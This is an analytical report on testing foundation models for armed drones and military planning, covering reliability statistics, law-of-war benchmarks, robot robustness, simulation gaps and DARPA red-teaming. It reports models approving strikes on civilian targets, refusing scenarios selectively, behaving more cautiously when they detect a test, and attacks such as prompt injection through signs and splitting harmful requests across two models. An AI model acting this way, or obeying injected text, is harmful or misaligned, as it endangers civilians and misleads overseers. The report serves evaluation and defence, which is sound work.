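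Testing prompts in pairs makes it easier to find what causes a change in behaviour. If two prompts differ only in a typing error and the system does consistently worse on one, the error is probably responsible. Because outputs vary, testers have to repeat both prompts before they can call a difference consistent. O'Brien doesn't expect identical answers to a repeated prompt. She would have testers count the different responses and mark each as acceptable or not. A planner that produces five different routes would pass if all five were good, but not if one went through a minefield.

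The paper surveys other people's research and doesn't report a trial of the whole approach or recommend particular sample sizes. O'Brien acknowledges that there are soon too many factors to test and tells evaluators to set priorities. Even with six factors at three levels each, completing 299 trials without a failure for every combination would take 217,971 trials. A designed experiment can identify which factors matter with far fewer trials, but it can't show that the system is 99% reliable in every combination.

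O'Brien recommends repeating the experiments as the system changes, which can require many more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs testers need to tell two versions of an agent apart. With the typical variation in their study, detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each version. Detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts per version on a benchmark of 500 problems. Small declines are equally hard to detect, so a vendor's update could make a system slightly worse without testers noticing.

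### When the grader is wrong

These counts assume that someone can tell a success from a failure. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time, and a grader judges 97% of both right and wrong answers correctly. The grader will report a failure in about 3.9% of trials, and three-quarters of those reports will be wrong. A second expert can review the reported failures, but usually nobody reviews the reported successes. If a grader catches only 80% of real failures, testers need 373 trials with no reported failures to support the claim that 299 would support with a perfect grader.

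Language models that act as judges also add some variation to test scores. *MemCode* lists the automatic judge's decisions on borderline answers among the reasons its scores changed between runs. O'Brien would use such judges only where there is exactly one right answer, and would have a jury of human experts score tasks that need judgement, such as summarising or resolving an ambiguity. She adds that a machine judge's score depends on both the system's and the judge's chance of being right, and that researchers are still working out how to calculate the combined uncertainty.

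Human experts make mistakes as well. If three officers each misjudge 5% of plans, independently of each other, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But officers who attended the same staff college may miss the same faults, and voting doesn't correct errors they share. Testers can look for such problems by having the officers grade some plans twice and by including plans with known faults to see how many they catch.

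### Human crews vary too

It's fair to object that people also vary. Two operators given the same order will fly different routes, and one operator may fly differently when tired. Armies don't require gunners to complete 2,995 trials without a failure before letting them shoot.

An army can accept a short test of a soldier because it already knows a lot about people. Selection excludes recruits with poor eyesight, for example, and training teaches the rest a common set of procedures. Nearly everyone also knows to stop at a cliff, so a driving examiner needn't check that a learner will. Testers have no comparable experience to support such assumptions about a foundation model. Atil and colleagues warn that unstable models may make errors quite unlike human ones, such as answering "none of the above" to a question that asks for one of the listed options. Crews also find it harder to guard against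 mistakes they wouldn't expect from a colleague.

Variation between people can even be a protection. If one gunner in a hundred would mistake a certain bus for a tank, the other 99 would hold fire. If a model tends to make that mistake, every drone running the same version probably does too, and an enemy who discovers this can exploit it against the whole fleet. The similarity between copies does help testers, because trials of one copy are evidence about the others if the hardware and settings match. A model also doesn't get tired during a long test.

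Testers could establish a human baseline by giving trained crews and the machine the same scenarios, information and time limits, with graders who don't know which responses came from people. If the crews picked the wrong truck in 4% of trials and the machine in 2%, it would be hard to justify rejecting the machine just for falling short of 99.9% accuracy. Testers would need about 1,140 independent trials each for the crews and the machine to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They should also measure how people perform when working with the machine. O'Brien suggests recording users' success rates and times with and without the language model.

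A lower average error rate wouldn't be enough to show that the machine is better than the crews, because its mistakes could be worse. The crews' errors might all be attacks on the wrong military truck, while the machine's include an attack on an ambulance. The result would also depend on which crews took part, since almost any system looks good beside novices. And it would apply only to scenarios like those in the test. Commanders have long experience of how trained crews cope with unfamiliar situations, but the machine's 2% error rate gives them no similar basis for predicting how it would behave in them.

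## What have tests of these models on military and robotic tasks found?

Researchers have asked language models about the law of war, had them command imaginary forces, and tested vision-language-action models on simulated robot arms. The best language models know most of the rules but still break some of them when they plan an attack. Robot models often fail at tasks they had mastered when someone moves the camera or the target. These tests are the closest public evidence about foundation models on military platforms, though none used such a platform.

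### Knowing the law and applying it

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. Each question has one right answer, taken from the text of a rule, so a program can score the answers. The paper mentions 21 models but lists scores for 20, from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Guessing among three options would give about 33%.

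Some of the questions have little to do with fighting. One is about what an ethics official should do when another office wants to know the status of a senior officer's financial disclosure. Another is about what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is the rule of proportionality, under which the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. But answering correctly doesn't require judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive in this case, which a commander would have to decide.

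Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and models from the same families then took the test. People checked every question against its source, which should have removed wrong answers, but a question may still be easier for models from the family that drafted it. Johns and colleagues warn that a strong score doesn't show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, asked for decisions instead of rules. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. Nine models each had to recommend a course of action in situations that involved, for example, human shields or a military target beside a protected building. The main legal measure was:

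compliance score = lawful decisions / all the points at which a legal constraint applied

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three large models with open weights scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small models scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. The best closed models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places.

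Small models did much better on the multiple-choice questions, where LLaMA 3 8B scored 88.7%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different small models, and those in *WARBENCH* were smaller. But it's easier to pick a rule from three options than to notice, unprompted, that a rule applies. Li and colleagues found that models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints also broke fewer of them.

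Three military-law experts wrote checklists, and three language models used them to mark the plans. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The study's weakest point is that all three were also being tested, so each helped to mark its own plans. The team compared the judges with human experts on only 27 scenarios. Claude and GPT each agreed with the experts on 25, and DeepSeek on 23. The published error rates imply that 14 of the 27 decisions were unlawful and that DeepSeek missed three of those. A majority vote of the three judges should miss fewer, but 14 cases are too few to estimate how many it would miss.

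GPT-5.4 Pro also refused to answer 18.4% of the scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%. The closed models refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was comparable. A commander could hardly rely on a planner that answered for some regions and not others. Framing can also change whether a model answers. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models tested by the evaluator Vals AI identified targets when asked, and almost all did once told it was for a game.

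### Small models and poor information

A drone has limited space and power for computers, so developers may compress the model it carries. One method, quantisation, stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16, so the compressed model needs less memory but its arithmetic is cruder. Li and colleagues compressed their three small models and ran all 136 scenarios again. These are the compliance scores:

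| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

The judges also gave each plan a score from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. For Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit compression lowered this score from 0.17 to 0.10, a loss of about 40%, and lowered the compliance score by about 75%. A tester who checked only whether the compressed model still made sensible plans would underestimate the damage. Even the 4-bit versions averaged 17 to 20 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop and met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios.

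These models planned very poorly even before compression, and the team didn't compress any of the large ones, so the results don't show how much planning ability a good model would lose. Fury's onboard models are also reportedly larger, at around 10 billion parameters. But compressing a model clearly produces a new test article.

Planning also got worse when information was missing or contradictory. Li and colleagues deleted sentences from the scenarios at random to simulate gaps in intelligence. Claude Opus 4.6's planning score was 0.84 with the full text, 0.82 with 20% of it missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions did more harm. When the team replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports, the score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the other. When a lot of the text was missing, they often relied on whatever simple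 figure remained, such as the number of troops on each side.

The marking scheme has no category for asking for more information, which a careful officer would do. Some of the drop may therefore come from the scoring, since a model that sensibly refused to choose a target would have lost points. But Li and colleagues read the outputs and report that the models didn't consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification.

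Having models write out their reasoning first helped a little. In the five models with a reasoning mode, compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average and the planning score by 0.02. The team suggests a simple version of this, an instruction to list three legal constraints before recommending anything. It seems worth trying in a planner that can take an extra minute, but a small onboard model that already takes 17 seconds doesn't have time to write much more text.

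### Fourteen turns of a simulated crisis

A model that makes a lawful first decision may make an unlawful one later. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six imaginary countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30, and the next prompt included a summary of what every country had done.

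Llama 3.1 attacked a civilian target at least once in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini met the study's standard for statistical significance.

Picking at random would produce 42 attacks on civilian targets over the 252 choices made by six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns. Compared with that, these averages show that even Llama mostly avoided such attacks. But a deliberate attack on a hospital is a war crime however many lawful choices precede it, so the share of simulations with at least one attack is a more useful figure.

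Drinkall also assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to each civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station or power plant. The models' strikes on these targets averaged 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are too crude to predict casualties because they come from only three historical incidents per target type, but they can still show a trend. A test of single decisions would have missed this increase.

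Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence, since half of the 30 options were strikes. The test also had no human baseline. Officers playing the same game might have chosen civilian targets less often than the models, or they might have treated it as just a game and chosen them more often.

### Robot arms in changed conditions

Tests of vision-language-action models resemble use on a platform in one important respect, because the model's actions change what its camera sees next. Many of them use 40 simulated tasks from a larger collection called LIBERO, in which a robot arm moves household objects, for example by putting a bowl on a stove. Several models complete more than 95% of these tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in tiny shifts in the objects' positions. A model can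 therefore do very well by memorising movements.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models after changing the camera position, the lighting, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction and three other things. According to *DIVA* (2026), the test has 10,030 task variants, and a model attempts each one once. Developers of newer models have since used the test as well. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some models completed before and after four of the changes. The first four rows come from Fei and colleagues, and the last two come from the models' developers, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

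| Model | No change | Camera | Lighting | Layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 87.0 | 67.3 | 88.6 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 | 91.2 |

UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT score less than two points apart on the standard tasks, but 55 points apart after the camera moves. A buyer who knew only the standard scores would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

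OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, which explains part of the difference because its view of the hand stays the same when the main camera moves. After the main camera moved, a version without the wrist camera completed 16.8% of tasks, compared with 59.7% for the version with it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43.0% and 67.3% of the tasks.

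The layout scores combine variants that add irrelevant objects to the scene with variants that move the object the robot has to pick up. Several models, including π0, performed well with added objects but badly when the target moved. Zhou and colleagues tested moved objects separately, with 50 attempts per task, and π0's success rate fell to zero. The stronger π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts in one group of tasks. A claim that a model is robust to layout changes therefore means little unless it specifies what moved and how far.

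Newer models do better, though usually on some changes and not others. w²VLA is almost unaffected by changes in wording and lighting, but it fails when the camera moves. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports that its model succeeds 98.3% of the time with changed lighting and 82.1% with changed layouts, but 69.7% with a moved camera. The best success rate with a moved camera among the models compared in *ΔWAM* is about 76%. That is well above the 66.4% of the best model in the original study, but a robot that fails about a quarter of its tasks when the camera is moved is still not dependable.

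### Whether the robot follows the instruction

In tests by Fei and colleagues, rewording the instruction hurt performance less than most other changes did. To check whether this was because the models understand language well, the team removed the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it on one group of object tasks, but much worse on tasks with many steps. The team then told the robot to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where it had learned to pick up alphabet soup. Success in such tests fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

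Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still carried out the task it had learned for that scene. When they removed the bottle it was supposed to pick up, it reached for the empty space where the bottle usually stood. These are examples from a few tasks rather than measured rates. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of rewording instructions. Its introduction describes models as very sensitive to paraphrases, but its results describe an apparent stability that the team attributes to memorisation.

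A model that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them. Suppose a drone has trained on a range where the target is always a truck at the crossroads. It would attack the truck when told to "strike the truck", "hit the lorry" or "engage the vehicle at the junction", but it might also attack the truck when told to "strike the radar on the hill". Testers should therefore pair each reworded order with one that calls for a different action, and check that the drone's behaviour changes.

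The models don't ignore language completely, though. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added distracting text to the instruction. Even with the mildest distraction, OpenVLA-OFT almost never succeeded, while five of the seven models tested kept between about 60% and 73% of their normal performance. So the same family of model can do an object task with no instruction at all and fail when the instruction includes distracting text, which a commander would not expect.

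### Blur, delay and the strength of a change

Chen and colleagues ran 93,800 simulated attempts in all. They tried 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths, including a blocked camera view, false position readings and delayed commands. The success rates of the seven models fell from between 79.0% and 97.0% without changes to between 39.7% and 62.7% with them. The team also calculated how much of its performance each model kept:

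share kept = success rate with changes / success rate without changes

π0.5, the best of the seven, kept about 65% of its performance (62.7 / 97.0). Blocking part of the view did the most harm, leaving models with only 32.7% of their performance on average. They kept 47.7% when commands arrived late and 70.2% when some commands were lost. Every model performed better with lost commands than with late ones, so anyone who puts a large model on a slow onboard computer should test the effect of the delay.

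The strength of a change can matter more than its kind. With mild motion blur, π0.5 kept 67.0% of its performance and another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68%. With strong blur, TBD-VLA still kept about 68%, but π0.5 kept 0.5%. In a test with mild blur alone, the two would have appeared to handle blur about equally well, and relying on that result would be a serious mistake for a drone that vibrates in flight.

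The averages depend on which changes the team chose. Ten of the 22 were visual, so a model that performs well on poor images gets a higher average than it would on a list with more kinds of delay. Chen and colleagues also tested only one change at a time, although smoke, glare and a bad position reading can easily occur together. The scores without changes also depend on the set-up. UniVLA completed 79.0% of the standard tasks here but 95.2% in the tests by Fei and colleagues, perhaps because of a limit of 220 steps per attempt or a different version of the model.

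General tests of AI also separate what a model can do from what it does dependably. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, uses two time horizons, mainly for software work. They are the lengths of task that a model completes 50% and 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The 80% horizon is shorter because models fail more often on longer tasks. A model can therefore manage tasks of a given length long before anyone should depend on it for them. Even the 80% horizon is far too lenient for an armed drone, because it allows one failure in five.

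### From a written answer to a drone

The written tests give the model much of the information a drone would have to work out from its sensors. In Drinkall's simulations, the list of possible strikes included one on a "civilian hospital". A drone gets an image of a flat roof, perhaps with a red cross that is faded or in shadow. It has to recognise the building as a hospital, recall that the law protects it, apply that rule to its order, and then turn away. *ARMOR 2025* tests only whether a model can recall the law. *WARBENCH* also tests whether it can apply the law, but describes the facts in writing.

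Suppose a drone recognises 90% of ambulances, applies the right rule to 99% of those it recognises, and carries out its decision correctly 98% of the time (the numbers are invented). It will handle about 87% of ambulances correctly. Perfect knowledge of the law would raise that to only 88%, while perfect recognition would raise it to 97%. The drone could therefore get an excellent score on a written test of the law and still attack ambulances regularly.

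A low score on a written test is more informative than a high one. A planner that approves a strike on a building described in the text as a hospital is unlikely to reject the strike when given a camera image instead. Armed forces could therefore use written tests to reject unsuitable models before paying for any flights. This applies only to models that make such decisions. A model that only translates "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" into a command doesn't need to know the law of war, and none of these tests measures how well it translates. Chandrasekaran and colleagues returned to their drone example in a 2025 presentation and recommended testing models for their specific operational use, but they gave no results for the drones.

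The robot tests do include images and movement, but the tasks involve bowls and soup cans on a table, with no enemy and no one to protect. A drone's camera also moves all the time, so developers would have to train the drone's model on changing views, and it might cope with a new viewpoint much better than a robot arm trained with a fixed camera. The scores therefore can't predict a drone's failure rate. The tests are more useful for identifying faults to look for, such as going to where the target usually stands.

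Most of the military studies used only text. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that the Vals study also included satellite pictures and synthetic drone images. Choosing a target in a picture is only part of a drone's job, however. None of the studies measured how often a moving platform attacks the wrong thing when it has to combine a spoken or written order, a legal rule and its own camera images. They also didn't compare such a platform with a trained crew on the same missions, or measure what it does after it loses its link to a larger model. The film of Fury and the public accounts of the Pentagon's swarm contest don't fill these gaps because they include no error counts. Armed forces may have better figures in classified reports.

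Researchers could start to fill the gap without a weapon or a test range. They could write a few hundred scenes and show each one to the same model as a text description, a drone image and a simulated flight. If the model spared an ambulance in 98% of the descriptions, 85% of the images and 70% of the flights, they would know how much its score on text descriptions overstates its performance, and which step to work on first.

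## Do test results hold for the platform in the field?

A score from a simulated flight measures how one version of a model performs in a simulator, with no notes from earlier missions and nobody trying to deceive it. A drone in the field can differ in all of these ways. Testers therefore need reasons to believe the result still applies, and those reasons are much weaker for a foundation model than for the survey drone.

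### What a simulator has to get right

Testers validate the survey drone's simulator against real flights, preferably ones that the engineers didn't use to tune its equations. If the simulated stopping distances are all within 2 metres of the real ones, testers can add 2 metres to the safety margin. The simulated field doesn't have to look realistic, because the controller takes in only a few numbers, such as speed and distance to the boundary, and a distance of 70 metres is the same input whether it comes from a satellite receiver or a simulator.

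A drone that steers by camera responds to the images it receives. A simulator's images, like computer-generated training pictures, can look realistic to engineers and still differ from reality in ways that affect the network. It's better to photograph a scene on the range, build the same scene in the simulator, and check whether the model gives the same output for both than to rely on how realistic the simulator looks. Testers then have to compare whole flights, because a small difference in the first image changes the drone's path and therefore every later image.

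People are even harder to simulate. Engineers can calculate drag, but they have no equations for how a bus driver reacts to a drone overhead. The driver may stop, speed up or turn round, and what the drone does next depends on that reaction. Spoken orders are also hard to simulate, because real commanders hesitate and change their minds. ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* reports that the Army Research Laboratory simulates terrain, sensor inputs and threats before live tests. The laboratory is also working on air and ground teams that take orders in natural language, and a simulator for those teams would need realistic soldiers as well.

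The Department of Defense calls the difference between simulated and real conditions the reality gap. It recommends running the platform's actual software inside the simulator, but this can cause timing errors. Suppose a model needs 0.2 seconds for each decision and the drone flies at 20 metres per second. The real drone covers 4 metres while the model computes. If the simulator runs at ten times real speed, the simulated drone covers 40 metres. If the simulator pauses until the model has finished, the simulated drone doesn't move, and the test leaves out the real drone's delay. Engineers can make the simulator advance by exactly 0.2 seconds per decision if they have measured the delay on the onboard computer. In the robot-arm tests, late commands cut the models' performance by about half.

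Studies that compare simulation with reality typically run several control models in both. They measure the gap in success rates and check whether the simulator ranks the models correctly. These invented results show why both measures are necessary:

| Control model | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 70% |
| C | 85% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 50% |

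The simulator ranks the four models correctly, and the correlation between the two columns is perfect. A buyer could use it to choose model A, but one who expected that model to fail 5% of the time would see four times as many failures.

Matching averages can be misleading too. Suppose a model fails in 10 of 100 simulated scenes and in 10 of the same 100 scenes on the range, but only one scene produces a failure in both. We would expect that much overlap by chance, so the simulator does not help testers find the scenes where the real drone will fail. Testers should therefore compare results scene by scene.

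Training can inflate a system's scores in simulated tests. In *Autonomous systems learn faster in low-fidelity simulations, says DARPA* (Hill, 2023), a DARPA programme manager explains that a system trained in a very detailed simulator can learn peculiarities of that simulator that the real world doesn't share. If testers use the same simulator, the model will score higher for having learned them. The Department of Defense prefers independent, government-owned simulators, which should reduce the problem.

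Some language models can also tell a test from real use, at least some of the time. If a model behaves more cautiously when it detects signs of a test, its score will overstate how cautious it is in service.

### Updates, compression and removed restrictions

Changing a model's prompt creates a new test article, just as retraining or compressing the model does. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that RACER's software can adapt a new model to unfamiliar terrain in about a day, while earlier vehicles often needed weeks of retraining. That speed would be very useful to a unit that has just arrived somewhere new. But showing 99% reliability at four trials a day takes 75 days without a failure, so the unit would be driving a version that nobody had tested to that standard.

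After an update, testers use regression testing, rerunning earlier tests to see whether the change broke anything that used to work. When engineers change how the survey drone lands, they can trace which requirements and tests involve the LAND mode and concentrate on those. They can't narrow down the tests this way after changing a neural network, because the same parameters contribute to many behaviours.

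A tiny recogniser shows how a small update can have distant effects. It gives each object a score and reports a tank if the score is above 1:

score = a × barrel + 0.5 × tracks

"Barrel" measures how strongly the object seems to have a gun barrel, and "tracks" is 1 if tracks are visible and 0 if they aren't. The recogniser misses tanks under netting because the netting hides their tracks, so the developers train it on more pictures of tanks under netting, which raises a from 0.9 to 1.3.

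| Object | Barrel | Tracks | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Tank under netting | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Lorry with a crane | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.04 |

After retraining, the recogniser finds the tank under netting, but it also reports a lorry with a crane as a tank. No lorry appeared in the new training pictures, so testers who checked only the improvement would miss the new fault. Anyone can work out what else an update will change in a recogniser with two features, but nobody can do so for one with billions of parameters, so testers have to rerun tests that seem unrelated to the update.

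Testers also have to compare the results for each order, not just the total score. Suppose the old version handles 950 of 1,000 test orders correctly and the new one handles 955. The update may have fixed 25 orders and broken 20 that used to work, and one of those 20 could be "cease fire". Some of the differences will be random variation, so testers should repeat the orders whose results changed before they conclude that the update was the cause.

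Compression rounds every parameter, and the rounding matters most when two options were nearly equal, as they may well be in a commander's difficult decisions. The drop in lawful decisions after compression in the *WARBENCH* tests is a good reason to test the compressed version, preferably on the computer the aircraft will carry.

A military customer may also want to remove the restrictions that make commercial models refuse some requests about violence. Jacobs notes that foundation models in weapons may have had their built-in constraints removed, and describes how Scout AI retrains such models for mission planning and perception. Any safety tests the original developer published covered a model that still had its restrictions. If that model refused 99% of requests to plan attacks on civilians, the figure doesn't apply once someone has trained it to refuse less. Retraining could also weaken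 related behaviour that the customer wanted to keep, such as warning that a building is a hospital. Scout AI's technology chief told reporters that its software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement, but only tests of the retrained version could show how well it does so.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation*, Freeman, Robert and Wojton recommend automatic retesting whenever a model changes, and periodic revalidation throughout its life. The periodic checks matter because a system's use can change while its software stays the same. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for buildings and other fixed targets. Aircrews had to learn new techniques to use it against moving vehicles, but with an orchestrator, a commander could request a kind of mission that nobody had tested just by typing a sentence.

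### Notes from earlier missions

Some systems built on language models store notes and include them in later prompts. A drone might record that a bridge is down, or that trucks on the north road usually belong to the enemy. On its next mission, its parameters and version number will be the same, but it may respond differently to a truck on that road.

Armed forces usually keep test results valid by freezing the software and testing again after any declared change. Richard and colleagues point out that stored notes can alter the software's behavior without triggering a retest, because nobody has a change to declare. They imagine software that maintains a picture of ships at sea while officers take turns on watch. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor records, without marking which is which. By the third watch, officers could be treating "Ship 14 is probably smuggling" as fact.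 Erasing the notes between watches would restore the system that testers approved, but each officer would have to start again, which the software was meant to prevent.

Testers can run the same mission with no notes and with several realistic sets of notes, then compare the results. Richard and colleagues cite research that compared an agent with and without memory in this way and showed that stored memories changed its behaviour. But testers can try only a few of the possible sets. Even 20 notes, each either present or absent, allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a real system writes its notes in free text, which allows far more.

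Correcting a note may not be enough either. Old and new versions of a fact can remain in memory together, and the old one may already have influenced other notes. If the drone learns that the trucks on the north road belong to an aid agency, someone has to make sure it also drops the plan to watch that road for enemy supplies.

A few systems may change their own parameters in service. The Department of Defense says this isn't yet widespread, but describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. That might keep it away from dirt roads as well as branches. A test shows only how such a vehicle behaves at the time, so part of the evidence has to come from monitoring it after fielding.

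### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Engineers normally test components first and then test them together. This saves work because each component should behave in the complete system much as it did alone, and because a written specification defines what the components pass to each other. If the navigation unit sends the survey drone's controller a distance in metres, testers can check every value in the permitted range.

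When an orchestrator gives other models their tasks in plain language, there is no such range. Suppose a planner tells a drone to "engage the truck if the area is clear". The order may fit a plan in which "clear" means free of civilians, while the drone's onboard model acts as though it means an unobstructed view. Both models could have passed their own tests, because neither test checked that the drone acted on the order in the sense the plan required. Testers can reduce this problem by testing the drone on real messages recorded from the planner, but the planner will keep producing new ones.

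Messages can also lose information about uncertainty. An onboard recogniser might report a possible tank with a score of 0.6. The planner summarises this as "tank at the crossroads", and a second drone receives an order to strike "the tank". The second drone's model has no way to recover the score. Richard and colleagues say that whether an error grows or fades along such a chain depends more on how the models are connected than on the error itself. A model later in the chain could catch the mistake if designers gave it the original image and an instruction to check.

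The parts of a system can each work well alone but rely on conflicting assumptions. Richard and colleagues give the example of a planning system that uses separate models for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each model may return a workable plan, but the plans could assume different positions for the same troops. Testers won't find this fault by testing each model alone.

The researchers also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, though each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Even the sum of the two separate rates is less than 6%, so testing each model alone would not have predicted the result for the pair. An attacker can do this by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless. The experiment involved deliberate misuse and not a military orchestrator, so the 43% can't be used to estimate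 how often Fury would fail, but it is a good reason for testers to attack the whole system as well as its parts.

Whole-system tests have a weakness too, because their outcomes vary so much between runs. Richard and colleagues mention ten recent designs for coordinating several models, and the reported effects of seven were smaller than that variation. If a tester connects the models differently and gets a slightly better score, the improvement may be due to chance.

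### An enemy who chooses the input

An average score depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a drone misreads one scene in a thousand because of an unusual pattern of light and shadow. It is 99.9% reliable if the pattern turns up by chance, but if an enemy discovers the pattern and can reproduce it, the drone may fail nearly every time it meets that enemy. Testers then need to know how hard the failure is to find and reproduce, which they can't learn from an average.

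Text that a language-processing model receives as information can also act as an instruction, a problem called prompt injection. For a drone that uses such a model, the text could be on a sign in view of the camera or in an intercepted message. The survey drone doesn't have this weakness because its code has no route from the words on a sign to a change of mode, whereas a foundation model processes the sign and the commander's order through the same network. Richard and colleagues warn that checking the format of incoming text doesn't make it safe. Testers can put irrelevant and hostile text into scenes and check that it doesn't change what the drone does. If the system keeps notes, they should also check later missions, because the text may have been saved in memory.

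An enemy can also alter objects so that a network misses or mislabels them. Armies have long used camouflage and dummy tanks, which deceive people too. But an alteration aimed at a network may look unremarkable to a person, so an operator watching the video might not notice anything wrong.

Laboratory results may exaggerate this danger. In the field, an altered object has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light, and perhaps against several kinds of sensor at once. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they had complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. An enemy would usually have less access, but could also combine altered objects with jamming or a computer intrusion, which laboratory studies often leave out. DARPA's *SABER*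 programme page describes the resulting security risks as largely unknown.

### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER, a 24-month programme, aims to measure those risks outside the laboratory. DARPA is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones that companies have already developed and that could enter service within one to three years. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model. An enemy may also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the data used in development.

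*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first exercise, a ground vehicle has to cross rough country to a goal while a red team tries to slow it down by degrading its perception. The second uses a rotary-wing drone on reconnaissance or strike missions. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment will last at least seven days, and the red team will have different amounts of access to the target system. Varying this access should show whether an attack still works when the attackers know little about their target.

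The programme compares performance with and without an attack:

P = N / B

B is the vehicle's average speed without an attack and N is its speed under attack. If the vehicle slows from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, P is 0.6. The programme then calculates the red team's effectiveness, R, from P, the time T and the cost C of producing the attack:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

T and C are on normalised scales, and the three weights add up to one. With equal weights, a P of 0.6, a T of 0.5 and a C of 0.4 give an R of 2. If the red team then halves its time and cost, R rises to about 2.86, an increase of 43%. That would meet the programme's goal of a 40% improvement by the last experiment, even though the vehicle would be just as vulnerable as before.

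R therefore measures how well the red team did. Someone deciding whether to field the vehicle should look at P, the original speeds, and whether the vehicle still detects people in its path. Average speed may not reveal a detection failure, because a vehicle that stops detecting people might not slow down at all. For the drone, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack, but the formula makes sense only if N is a success rate, because otherwise a better attack would lower the red team's score.

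SABER would probably not have covered a system like Fury. In March 2025, DARPA told bidders to assume small networks that classify what the sensors pick up, with no large language models or other foundation models. It also told them to assume that platforms operate independently, though it left open experiments with swarms. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already attacking generative AI in its own tests, but wasn't concentrating on the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. Neither effort focuses on a foundation model in control of an armed vehicle. DARPA may have widened the programme since then, and some of the red team's methods would probably work against such a vehicle.

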